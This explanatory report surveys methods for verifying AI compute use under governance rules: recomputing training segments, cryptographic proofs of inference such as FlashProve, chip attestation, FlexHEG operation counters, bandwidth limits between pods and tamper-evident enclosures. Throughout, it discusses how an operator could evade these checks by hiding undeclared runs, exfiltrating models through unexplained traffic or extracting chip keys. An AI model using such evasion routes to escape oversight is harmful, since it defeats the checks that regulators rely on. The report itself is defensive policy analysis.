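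A different type of chip may divide a sum differently, and so may the same chip when it processes a different number of items at once. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes another common explanation for differing results, in which parts of a chip work in parallel and the order of addition depends on which part finishes first. In training, each difference affects the next update, so the results of two honest runs gradually diverge. A verifier has to keep segments short enough that this divergence stays small.

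The usual solution is a tolerance. Choi and colleagues use a test that measures the error relative to how far training moved the model:

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance moved from the starting checkpoint

If training moved the parameters by 10 units and the repeat ended 0.05 units from the recorded result, the error is 0.5 per cent. The verifier can set the tolerance by repeating honest segments many times on the machines it expects to use, then choosing a value that nearly all the repeats meet. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies recomputation to fine-tuning and inference, uses a tolerance for the recomputed numbers but requires the hashes to match exactly, to show that nobody has changed the records.

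A tight tolerance causes false alarms. If one honest segment in a thousand fails, a verifier that checks 300 has a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in an honest run. Repeating the failed segment would clear most failures caused by random noise, but not those caused by a lasting difference between two types of chip. *A system overview* adds that a mismatch could come from a faulty memory bit or a mistake in the checking software. It recommends that the parties agree in advance on stages of disclosure that end with a finding of either error or intent. Otherwise an operator could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

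A loose tolerance makes cheating possible. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, permitted errors that all pointed in the same direction could change the model as much in 100 segments as one whole segment of training would. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) discusses the same problem in inference, where an operator could hide information or undeclared computation in the differences that approximate matching allows.

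Some researchers have therefore tried to remove the differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the original machine calculates with more precision than the final result needs, rounds after intermediate steps and records some of its rounding decisions for the checker to follow. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same trained models. But the larger of the two models had only 117 million parameters, about 1/3,500 as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and the chips were older than those in current frontier clusters.

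*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that software imitating the chip can predict every rounding decision. The original machine doesn't have to change how it calculates or use the slower settings that force repeatable results. The paper found that two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers, already give repeatable results as long as they avoid operations in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same number in no fixed order. The results still vary with how the work is arranged, so the checker has to know the arrangement to predict them.

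If this holds up on large commercial services, a verifier would no longer need tolerances and could reject an inference result that differed by a single bit. It does not yet remove the need for tolerances in frontier training, where thousands of chips also have to combine their results in the same order. Some developers already accept slightly slower training to make it repeatable. DeepSeek has reportedly described its slowdown as minimal, and Thinking Machines reportedly puts its own at about 5 per cent.

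Exact recomputation has advanced further for inference than for training. The engineering firm Amodo Design published a note on verification algorithms for both in June 2026. A verifier could start by checking inference, and rely on audits of finished models until it had a reliable way to check training. This approach would suit a rule on which models a company may use, but it would not measure how much computation went into training them.

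### Computation that nobody declared

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, and a verifier repeats every declared segment without finding an error. Over 90 days, the declared work accounts for 95 per cent of the chips' time. At 40 per cent utilisation, the remaining 5 per cent could perform:

100,000 × 0.05 × 90 × 3.4 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This unexplained capacity is enough to train a model above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without declaring it. One such site could not exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP this way, but seven working together could. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP at this one site, the verifier would have to reduce unexplained capacity to about 3.3 per cent. Power readings are too imprecise for this, since the tightest bound Kimpson and colleagues calculated was 5.9 per cent.

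Baker and colleagues propose combining recomputation with compute accounting. The verifier shows that each declared job is genuine, then checks whether the jobs add up to the total compute it expects from the site. The records it already has help with part of this accounting. For example, if a declared segment took 130 seconds and trusted machines of the same type could do their share in 117, then 10 per cent of the time is unexplained. But a small trusted cluster doesn't have the network delays of a cluster with 25,000 chips, so those delays may explain part of the difference. Baker and colleagues list how to predict the best utilisation a given workload could achieve as an open research problem.

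Proof of work would reduce the need for such predictions. A chip with no declared work runs a calculation that takes a known time and that the verifier can check quickly. If the chip returns the answers on time, it had little capacity left for anything else. Proof of memory applies the same idea to storage. The verifier fills the memory the declared work doesn't need with random data, then asks questions the chip can answer quickly only if it still holds that data. *notes on software based compute usage verification* credits other researchers with a related idea of exhausting the memory. Its author thinks the note is fairly likely to contain major errors.

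A verifier could also erase memory at intervals so that a hidden run would lose its progress, but the erasure would have to be almost complete. The site's 100,000 chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 8,000 terabytes in total. Erasing 99.9 per cent would leave 8 terabytes, more than the 4.9 needed to store a complete checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a verifier must erase more than 99.99 per cent of a single server rack's memory to remove checkpoints reliably, which may be impractical because the chips' own software can use memory that outsiders cannot inspect. The post considers proof of work and proof of memory probably practical, but says that nobody has demonstrated a robust version.

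Another approach is to check a cluster's traffic instead of monitoring every chip, because a hidden run is of little use unless its results leave the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would have the operator commit to all traffic into and out of the cluster. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* routes the traffic through a verifier's device, which records hashes of it in encrypted form. The verifier then picks outputs at random and asks the operator to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs would produce them. The more accurately the permitted calculation predicts the outputs, the less other information they can carry.

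Whether this is enough depends on how much traffic remains unexplained. Suppose the site sends out a gigabyte per second, and the verifier can explain all but 1 per cent of it. The remaining 10 megabytes per second could carry a hidden model of 800 gigabytes out of the site in 22 hours. To extend that to 90 days, the verifier would have to explain all but about 0.01 per cent. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, it is unclear whether recomputing outputs can bring the unexplained share below even 1 per cent. A limit of 0.01 per cent would still let people outside use a hidden model kept at the site, because a model's answers are much smaller than the model itself. At 4 bytes per token, that share of the traffic could carry 25,000 tokens per second.

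*A system overview* combines most of these methods. Simple devices on the network hash all the traffic, the operator stores the originals, and the verifier checks random samples and accounts for the remaining time and memory. Its author wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to use existing components so that states could install it within weeks or months. The design is still a draft, and its author asks readers how large a hidden run would have to be to matter. The arithmetic above suggests that the answer would be very different for limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

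Inspectors could also sample chips at random. Shavit assumes that each chip occasionally records a hash of the part of a model in its memory, which requires secure hardware. Inspectors would ask the operator for a training history that explains each hash from the chips they pick. In his example, checking about 60 chips a year at a site with 100,000 H100s gives a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end. A small sample is enough because such a run would use about half the chips for a month at peak speed. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, would require about 24,000 checks a year. These odds apply to runs that reach at least twice the stated size, because a hash recorded early in a run does not show that the run later broke the rule.

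### Proofs of inference

A verifier can ask for a cryptographic proof that a calculation was done correctly instead of repeating it. The operator first commits to a model's parameters. After a calculation, it produces a proof that the stated output follows from the stated input and those parameters. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the parameters. The verifier also needs no trusted cluster, because an ordinary processor can check the proof.

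Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the parameters | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
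| Producing proofs | 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, puts the range at roughly 70 to 95 times, compared with processing a prompt. Generating a long reply normally uses chips less efficiently than processing a prompt of the same length, so the ratio may be lower for long replies. Even so, a company that proved every reply would need far more chips for the proofs than for the service.

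The company could instead commit to all its replies and then prove a random sample of them. Proving one in a thousand would add 7 to 9 per cent to its GPU time. By the sampling formula, if a different model had produced 1 per cent of the replies, 300 proofs would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. One H100 could produce 300 proofs in about 47 minutes if each covered 1,024 tokens. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also look for a faster method, because full proofs can take hundreds of seconds to produce.

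FlashProve's larger limitation is that it proves a somewhat different calculation from the one companies normally run. It uses whole numbers and 4-bit parameters, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a weaker guarantee from a test that allows other tokens.

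The security guarantee is also incomplete. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and a slow version of the checker, but not the fast version meant for everyday use. The two versions agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code match. The published code is an unmaintained research prototype, and Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

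Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to have solved the mismatch with ordinary inference. The method sets limits on the rounding in each operation, so a company would not have to change its software or number format. In tests on five models, it rejected none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows of calculations. This shows the limits are wide enough for honest work, but not how much a dishonest operator could do within them. The paper is a single-author preprint, and other researchers would need to test its claims before a regulator relied on them.

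Enter.co's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require a company to prove that it serves only approved models, without the regulator seeing the models' parameters or the company's hardware. Such proofs would be useful under a licensing rule but not enough for a compute rule, because they would not show how much computation went into training a model. They also would not show that a site's chips had spent their time on the proved replies, since the company could have generated those replies elsewhere.

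### Proofs of training

A proof of training has to cover much more than a proof of inference, because each training step also includes a backward pass and a weight update, and starts from the previous step's result. Researchers have published zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep neural networks, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to make such proofs efficient for large language models.

No one has measured how much computation it would take to prove a frontier training run, but FlashProve's overhead gives a rough idea. If a proof of training also took 70 times the original computation, proving an entire run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Proving 300 of 100,000 segments would take 21 per cent of the original run's computation (0.3 per cent × 70), while repeating the same segments on trusted machines would take 0.3 per cent. The extra computation might be worthwhile for two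 states that could not agree on any trusted machines, but a domestic regulator would have little reason to require it.

*Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* proposes that the operator commit to points in the run and prove a random sample of them. Observations of the network would help show that the proofs match the work done on the chips. The design starts with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, because they have the simplest structure. It starts with pre-training because that stage takes the largest single share of the computation and produces the model that is later fine-tuned. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, on which Anthropic tested FlashProve.

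## Chips that record or limit their own use

Repeating or proving parts of a declared run confirms those parts, but does not show what a site's chips did the rest of the time. A chip that reliably recorded all its work could show this, and a chip that blocked forbidden work could prevent a violation. Current AI chips can sign statements about the software they load, but nobody has yet shown that a chip can keep a complete record that its owner cannot alter.

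### From a hardware key to a signed statement

Attestation depends on a pair of keys. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key, as the standards body Trusted Computing Group explains in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). Only the chip can sign with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Producing and checking a statement then takes five steps:

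1. When the chip starts, a function called secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the low-level code that runs the device.
2. The chip calculates hashes of the software it loads.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, so its owner cannot pass off an old statement as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

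Lucid Computing develops verification tools. Its documentation, *Independent Attestation Verification*, lists these items as part of the evidence file that customers can download. Customers can check the file against the chip vendor's certificates without trusting Lucid.

A training run needs a longer record, because the chip keeps loading code and data after startup. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a method from the firm EQTY Lab in which the hardware keys sign a temporary key, and the temporary key signs whatever the chip loads later. An auditor with the full logs can match them to the signatures and work out the operation count from the code and data.

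A trusted execution environment protects the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. Chip makers sell a version of it as confidential computing. It could let a regulator test a developer's model without seeing the model, and without the developer seeing the tests. Both sides would first inspect the program that runs the tests, and the hardware would sign and release only the agreed result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined.

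A chip's signed statements can all be genuine and still give an incomplete record. If a chip runs 100 jobs and its owner hands over 99 statements, every signature will be valid but one job will be missing. Baker and colleagues propose a form of secure boot that the owner cannot switch off, so that the chip always loads software that logs every job. The software would also have to recognise models and data that the owner had disguised, which is still an unsolved problem.

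### What current chips lack

Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have all built or announced some form of confidential computing. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's early version covered only one server at a time, and that Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

| Function | On current AI chips? | Problem for a compute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and software hashes | Yes, on chips with attestation | The owner may be able to extract the key |
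| Protected execution | Yes, on some chips | It may not withstand physical tampering |
| Operation counters | Yes, on the H100 | The owner may be able to change the readings |
| Log of every job | No | The owner can leave jobs out |
| Running total across a cluster | No | Each chip's count covers only its own work |
| Enclosure that shows tampering | No | Inspectors may not notice an altered chip |

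The H100's counters already track operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. According to Ansari, adapting these counters is the cheapest way to meter compute but also the easiest to defeat, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Another proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each deducting the chip's work from a permitted allowance. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 per cent. Chip area is therefore not the main obstacle. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research because there are no working prototypes.

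### One count across a cluster

A rule on training runs needs a count combined across chips, because thousands of chips contribute to one model. Petrie and Aarne's design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, provides this. It adds a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip or group of chips and seals the processor and chips in a secure enclosure. In the version that counts operations, all data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through a component called an interlock.

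After a power cut long enough to clear the chip's memory, each interlock starts with a new identity and a count of zero. It then counts the chip's operations. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every chip that could have influenced the data and how many operations each had performed. The receiving interlock copies any new entries, and where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

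Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. Chip A's log then lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. If the chips had exchanged only running totals, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and counted its own operations twice.

A developer could also bring earlier work into the cluster as data, for example by describing a partly trained model as an ordinary file. The interlock therefore records the size and a hash of all incoming data. An auditor must later confirm either what the data was, perhaps by checking samples, or that it already existed some months earlier. The second check slows attempts to build one run on another, though it does not reveal the data's origin. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months if the hardware stopped each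 run at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposed a three-month delay.

Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, as long as the log kept a running total. This allowance would be difficult to apply to a busy chatbot. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100s serving Llama 3.1 405B could take in up to 85 kilobytes of text a second. At that rate, about 660 gigabytes would enter over 90 days, not much less than the 810 gigabytes that the model's parameters take up at 16 bits each.

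Petrie and Aarne calculate that the log would take about 30 megabytes for a million sources. Each chip's entry takes 16 bytes for its identity, 12 for its count and one bit to mark it as a chip, which comes to 28 megabytes for a million chips. The 25,000-chip cluster from the opening example would need 0.7 megabytes. But an entry for outside data takes a 32-byte hash, and a long run may have many such entries. If the interlocks hashed each of Llama's training batches separately, they would add nearly a million entries.

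The estimate also assumes that the chips exchange gigabytes at a time, so a 30-megabyte log adds little. The log would add 0.004 per cent to a full 810-gigabyte model update, but it would be some 900 times larger than the intermediate values for a single token, which take up about 33 kilobytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some nodes could summarise the counts of whole groups, but they have not tested the scheme on a cluster.

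The scheme relies on an accurate count from each chip, which Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can get from counters, code or power readings. Even an accurate count would not match every definition of training compute. It would include operations repeated to save memory, which the Frontier Model Forum excludes. It could also miss failed attempts at generating synthetic data if the chips never passed them on, although the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data that is later discarded.

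### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

A verifier could also restrict what a cluster can do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection is enough for a pod serving a language model, which sends and receives only text, but it would hinder a pod in a large training run, which usually has to exchange updates to the whole model.

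One estimate of the difference in bandwidth between training and inference uses Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives about 810 gigabytes of updates every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, Meta's data imply that 128 chips can read about 40,000 tokens per second, which is 85 kilobytes per second at 17 bits per token. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

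Distributed training can work with less bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart assume that developers could exchange updates a hundredth as often and compress them to a hundredth of the size, which would reduce the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for inference but only about a hundredth of the speed this kind of training needs. Loading the model onto a pod at that speed would take 75 days, so a switch would have to allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

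The equipment could be ready in under two years, and inspectors could check it without seeing the developer's code or model. Developers could still train models inside a single pod, but a pod of 128 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation would perform only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, well below the EU threshold.

Scher and Thiergart list several drawbacks:

- A government that left the agreement could quickly restore the fast connections.
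- Inspectors would have to rule out hidden connections, perhaps by enclosing each pod in a cage that blocks radio signals.
- The limit might prevent a pod from generating images or video, which take far more data than text.
- The right limit depends on the model, the pod size and the training method, so the verifier would have to keep revising it.

The limit would lose most of its effect if developers reduced communication by another factor of 100, because distributed training would then need only 131 kilobytes per second. That is a lot to expect, since even the first 10,000-fold reduction is an extrapolation that multiplies results from separate experiments, including one on models with about a billion parameters and another on fine-tuning. The verifier could also tighten the limit, because text compresses well. Training with a model's layers split across pods requires less communication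 than exchanging full updates, but it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training in the same example.

A shift towards synthetic data is a more immediate problem. If 90 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP total goes into generating text, limited pods can do that part at full speed. 3,250 H100s with ordinary connections could do the remaining 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Reinforcement learning would be harder to move to limited pods, because the pods would need new copies of the model throughout the run.

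The chips could also enforce such limits themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers hardware that restricts how many AI chips can connect to one another. In FlexHEG, the guarantee processor would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take computation equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity.

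### Software, added devices or new chips

A verifier that needs evidence soon has to start with chips already in use. Software on these chips can produce signed records, but the owner can run other software that keeps none. Firmware could make a chip stop unless it regularly receives a licence, but this would require the manufacturer's help and could be vulnerable to physical attack.

A separate device avoids some of these weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the wider cluster, because data already passes through it and other manufacturers can make replacements. A new chip design could give the guarantee processor better access to the chip's work and make it harder to remove, but the verifier would have to wait for new chips to replace the old ones.

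| Route | Lead time | Cost | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on existing chips | Shortest, since early tools exist | Mainly engineering and audits | The chip's maker, and the owner not to tamper |
| Devices added to servers | 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) or 2–4 years if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) | $10–100 million to develop, plus manufacture and installation | The device's designers, makers and installers |
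| New chip designs | 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) or 3.7–7.9 years (Petrie and Aarne) | Potentially the replacement of millions of chips | The designer and factory of the whole chip |

Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Waiting for owners to upgrade would avoid most of this expense, and the longer lead times allow this. But Petrie and Aarne count an old chip as replaced once it is no longer useful for frontier development. A rule with a fixed compute threshold needs a stricter test, because 32,500 old H100s can still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The verifier would therefore have to track the old chips or remove them.

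Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. This now looks unlikely, because their fastest estimate assumed a major development effort and easy integration. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 and about $4 million in funding. That funding is less than half the low end of the development budget in the table.

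*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding test, in which a government-funded institute will try to defeat a system that Lucid Computing plans to build. Lucid will not see the institute's test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if they are negative. The system must detect unauthorised changes in chips' location and excess network traffic, and estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks. These are targets, not yet evidence that the system works. Even if Lucid meets the last one, a 10 per cent error at a site that performed 10²⁶ FLOP would be 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the whole EU threshold.

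### When the owner can open the chip

A chip's owner may be the attacker and have years of physical access to the hardware, whereas ordinary computer security often assumes a remote attacker. Because such an owner might extract a chip's key, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. The method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. It would help establish which chip was replying, but not whether the chip's operation count was correct.

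The history of hardware security gives little reason for confidence. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features. They also found that leading AI chips lack a dedicated security module and that companies rarely invite outside experts to attack their products. Manufacturers often cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip has left the factory.

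Ansari argues that the goal should be tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof chips. A tamper-evident enclosure must show inspectors that someone has opened it, but it does not have to keep the owner out. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and would have to alter 3,250 of them to hide a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors examine 91 chips at random and always recognise tampering, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching the owner. A firmware flaw is worse, because the owner might exploit it on every chip without opening an enclosure.

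Seals and cameras are available now, but an enclosure for Nvidia's B200 has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. The enclosure also makes repairs harder. Hardware faults interrupted Meta's Llama run about six times a day, and while many such faults may not require opening a server, some do. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build than one around each chip, but it has to be opened more often and gives an intruder access to more chips at once.

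Tamper evidence is enough to verify past use if a state wants to avoid being caught, but it cannot stop a state that openly leaves an agreement. Stopping such a state would require an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne think national governments could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per chip is unknown.

### Hardware that rivals can both accept

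A state may also distrust the company that made the chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off-switches. A Chinese buyer would find it hard to tell a back door from a function that lets a US company locate or stop a chip.

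Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, requires that the owner can trust the device and that it has no hidden channel for surveillance. The verifier has the opposite worry, that the state under inspection may have helped design the hardware and left itself a way around the checks. This matters especially for FlexHEG if, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, its most distinctive advantages are in international governance.

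Joint inspection could address both concerns. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act only on a result that at least two of them produce. These checks are more practical for a small processor than for a whole AI chip, whose design is a trade secret. But according to Baker and colleagues, matching a scanned chip to its published design is an open research problem.

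The parties also have to agree on who can change the firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring a set number of parties to sign each update. If three out of five must sign, no single government can shut down another's chips or remove the rule, but any three could block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. If the chips depend on licences to enforce updates, an owner with a three-month licence could ignore a new limit for long enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,500 H100s.

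Verification may be easier if it doesn't rely on the AI chips at all. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that instead hashes network traffic and repeats samples of the work, so neither side has to trust the other's AI chips. Both sides still have to inspect the hashing devices and make sure that no traffic bypasses them, and they would get a less direct view of what each chip computed.

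## What a verification method must show before policy relies on it

A method can work well in a laboratory and still be a poor basis for a law or a treaty. Laboratory results rarely show how often it would accuse compliant operators, whether a determined state could defeat it, or what should happen after an alarm. Before relying on a method, a regulator or a group of states could take eight steps in order:

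1. State exactly what claim the method should verify.
2. Name the adversary who might try to defeat it.
3. Set tolerable rates of missed violations and false alarms.
4. Test it on known workloads.
5. Have an independent team try to defeat it.
6. Repeat the tests on a full-size cluster.
7. Measure which secrets it exposes.
8. Agree on what follows an alarm.

Several of the methods described so far have passed the first and fourth steps, but none has passed all eight.

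### The claim and the adversary

The claim that a site complied is too vague to test. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal version of Scher and Thiergart's report, separates three claims: where the chips are, that they are not being used for large-scale training, and that a model's evaluation results are genuine. Evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, FlashProve can show that a reply came from a particular model, but it gives no evidence of how much compute was used to train that model.

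Narrow rules need fewer checks. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how many chips a state may own requires the verifier only to rule out hidden chips, because it doesn't matter how the chips are used. A rule that a company must run the model it advertises requires only a check of declared work. But a limit on training compute requires the verifier to check declared runs, look for undeclared training at known sites and rule out hidden sites.

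A claim that a method can detect forbidden training runs must also include the smallest amount of compute it can detect. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer splits a run between two sites, with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a known site and 5 × 10²⁵ at a hidden one. Each part is below the limit, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. Anyone who splits a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP between two sites must then do more than 5 × 10²⁵ at one of them, where a check should find it.

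Kimpson's monitor passes this first step because it tests whether a chip did anything other than its declared work over a few seconds. A verifier would still need a separate argument to get from that result to the total compute used in a training run.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the most demanding adversary. It assumes that the inspected government is working with all of its domestic companies, and that the verifying government and its companies are trying to steal the other side's models. It also assumes that both sides have the best hacking skills in the world and can secretly rehearse their attacks on a copy of the equipment.

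If one attack in 50 succeeds in a test, the method has stopped 98 per cent of them, but a state that had found the successful attack in rehearsal would use only that one. Experiments on workload classification have mostly involved weaker opponents, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier lost much of its accuracy when the attacker had studied it.

### How low error rates can mislead

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 sites, two of which are hiding forbidden training. Its check detects 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant sites. On average, it flags 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 violators and 0.02 × 998 ≈ 20 compliant sites, so about two of the roughly 22 flagged sites are violators.

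The check classifies 98 per cent of all sites correctly, yet a flagged site has only a 9 per cent chance of being a violator. Only 2 of the 1,000 sites are violators, so even a small error rate among the 998 compliant sites produces more false flags than correct ones. If 100 of the sites were violators, the same check would flag 95 of them and 18 compliant sites, and a flagged site would have an 84 per cent chance of being a violator.

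A second check can help a great deal. The table compares several ways of using a second check with the same error rates as the first. In the last row, the second check repeats three-quarters of the first one's false alarms.

| Rule for flagging a site | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Two independent checks, both positive | 1.8 | 0.4 | 82% |
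| Two independent checks, either positive | 2.0 | 40 | 5% |
| Two related checks, both positive | 1.8 | 15 | 11% |

Requiring two independent positive results removes almost all false alarms but lowers detection from 95 to 90 per cent. The verifier needs the second check only at the 22 sites the first one flagged, so it can use a slow, expensive method such as an inspection.

The related checks add little because they fail for the same reason. Suppose both measure electricity use, and 15 compliant sites run large batches of inference that look like training on any power meter. The second meter will then wrongly flag the same 15 sites as the first. Shared blind spots are just as harmful when the verifier acts on either alarm. If the 5 per cent of violators that escape the first meter do so by smoothing their power use, a second meter will miss them too, and detection will stay at 95 per cent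 instead of rising to the 99.75 per cent that two independent checks would achieve.

A power meter and recomputation are a better pair. Smoothing power use doesn't stop recomputation from exposing false declared results, and an unusual batch of inference that looks suspicious on the meter doesn't change the result of rerunning a training segment. The verifier should still test both methods against the same attacks and the same unusual but innocent workloads, and count how often they fail together, because using different equipment doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

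By this standard, the simulated site meter comes closest to acceptable error rates. Kimpson and colleagues recorded three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, a rate that would produce about 1.5 a day across 1,000 sites. An inspectorate could handle that many if real sites behaved like the simulation. Kimpson's monitor for single chips is supported by real recordings, but too few hours of them to establish a false-alarm rate.

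### Three inspections or seven

Tests can estimate the error rates but can't determine which rates a government should accept. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and strategy, illustrates this with the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

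Suppose, as an illustration, that there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would have a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have an 81 per cent chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 6 and 14 per cent. A seismologist could calculate these figures but could not say which was enough, because that depended on how much harm a few secret tests would do and how much spying the inspections would allow.

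The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspections. AI negotiators could face a similar choice. They might, for example, agree to limit large pre-training runs but leave out reinforcement learning because it is harder to distinguish from ordinary inference.

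### Tests, attacks and scale

The fourth, fifth and sixth steps need experiments. The table shows how far the studies described in earlier sections have got with each method.

| Method | Known workloads | Attack by outsiders | Cluster scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing a chip's current | Passed on one chip at a time | Not reported | Not reported |
| Metering a whole site | Simulation only | Not reported | Simulation only |
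| Recomputing training | Passed on small models | Outsiders spoofed early versions | Not reported |
| Proving inference | Passed on Llama 4 Maverick | Not reported | Not reported |
| Checking location by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100s | Not reported | Not reported |
| Counting operations across linked chips | Early prototype of the hardware | Not reported | Not reported |

For most of these methods, the people who built the detector also designed the attacks on it. They know its weaknesses, but may overlook those that come from their own assumptions. Recomputation is an exception, because outside attacks on the early schemes led researchers to design stronger tests.

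Official certification cannot replace such attacks. Baker and colleagues describe how, in 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, which protects cryptographic keys, despite its high security certification. One expert they interviewed said that security researchers had broken every dedicated hardware security module they got hold of. Repeated attack and repair can improve security, however. In the early 2010s, iPhone users could often bypass Apple's software restrictions, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. This improvement took Apple years, and the phones' owners were not rival states.

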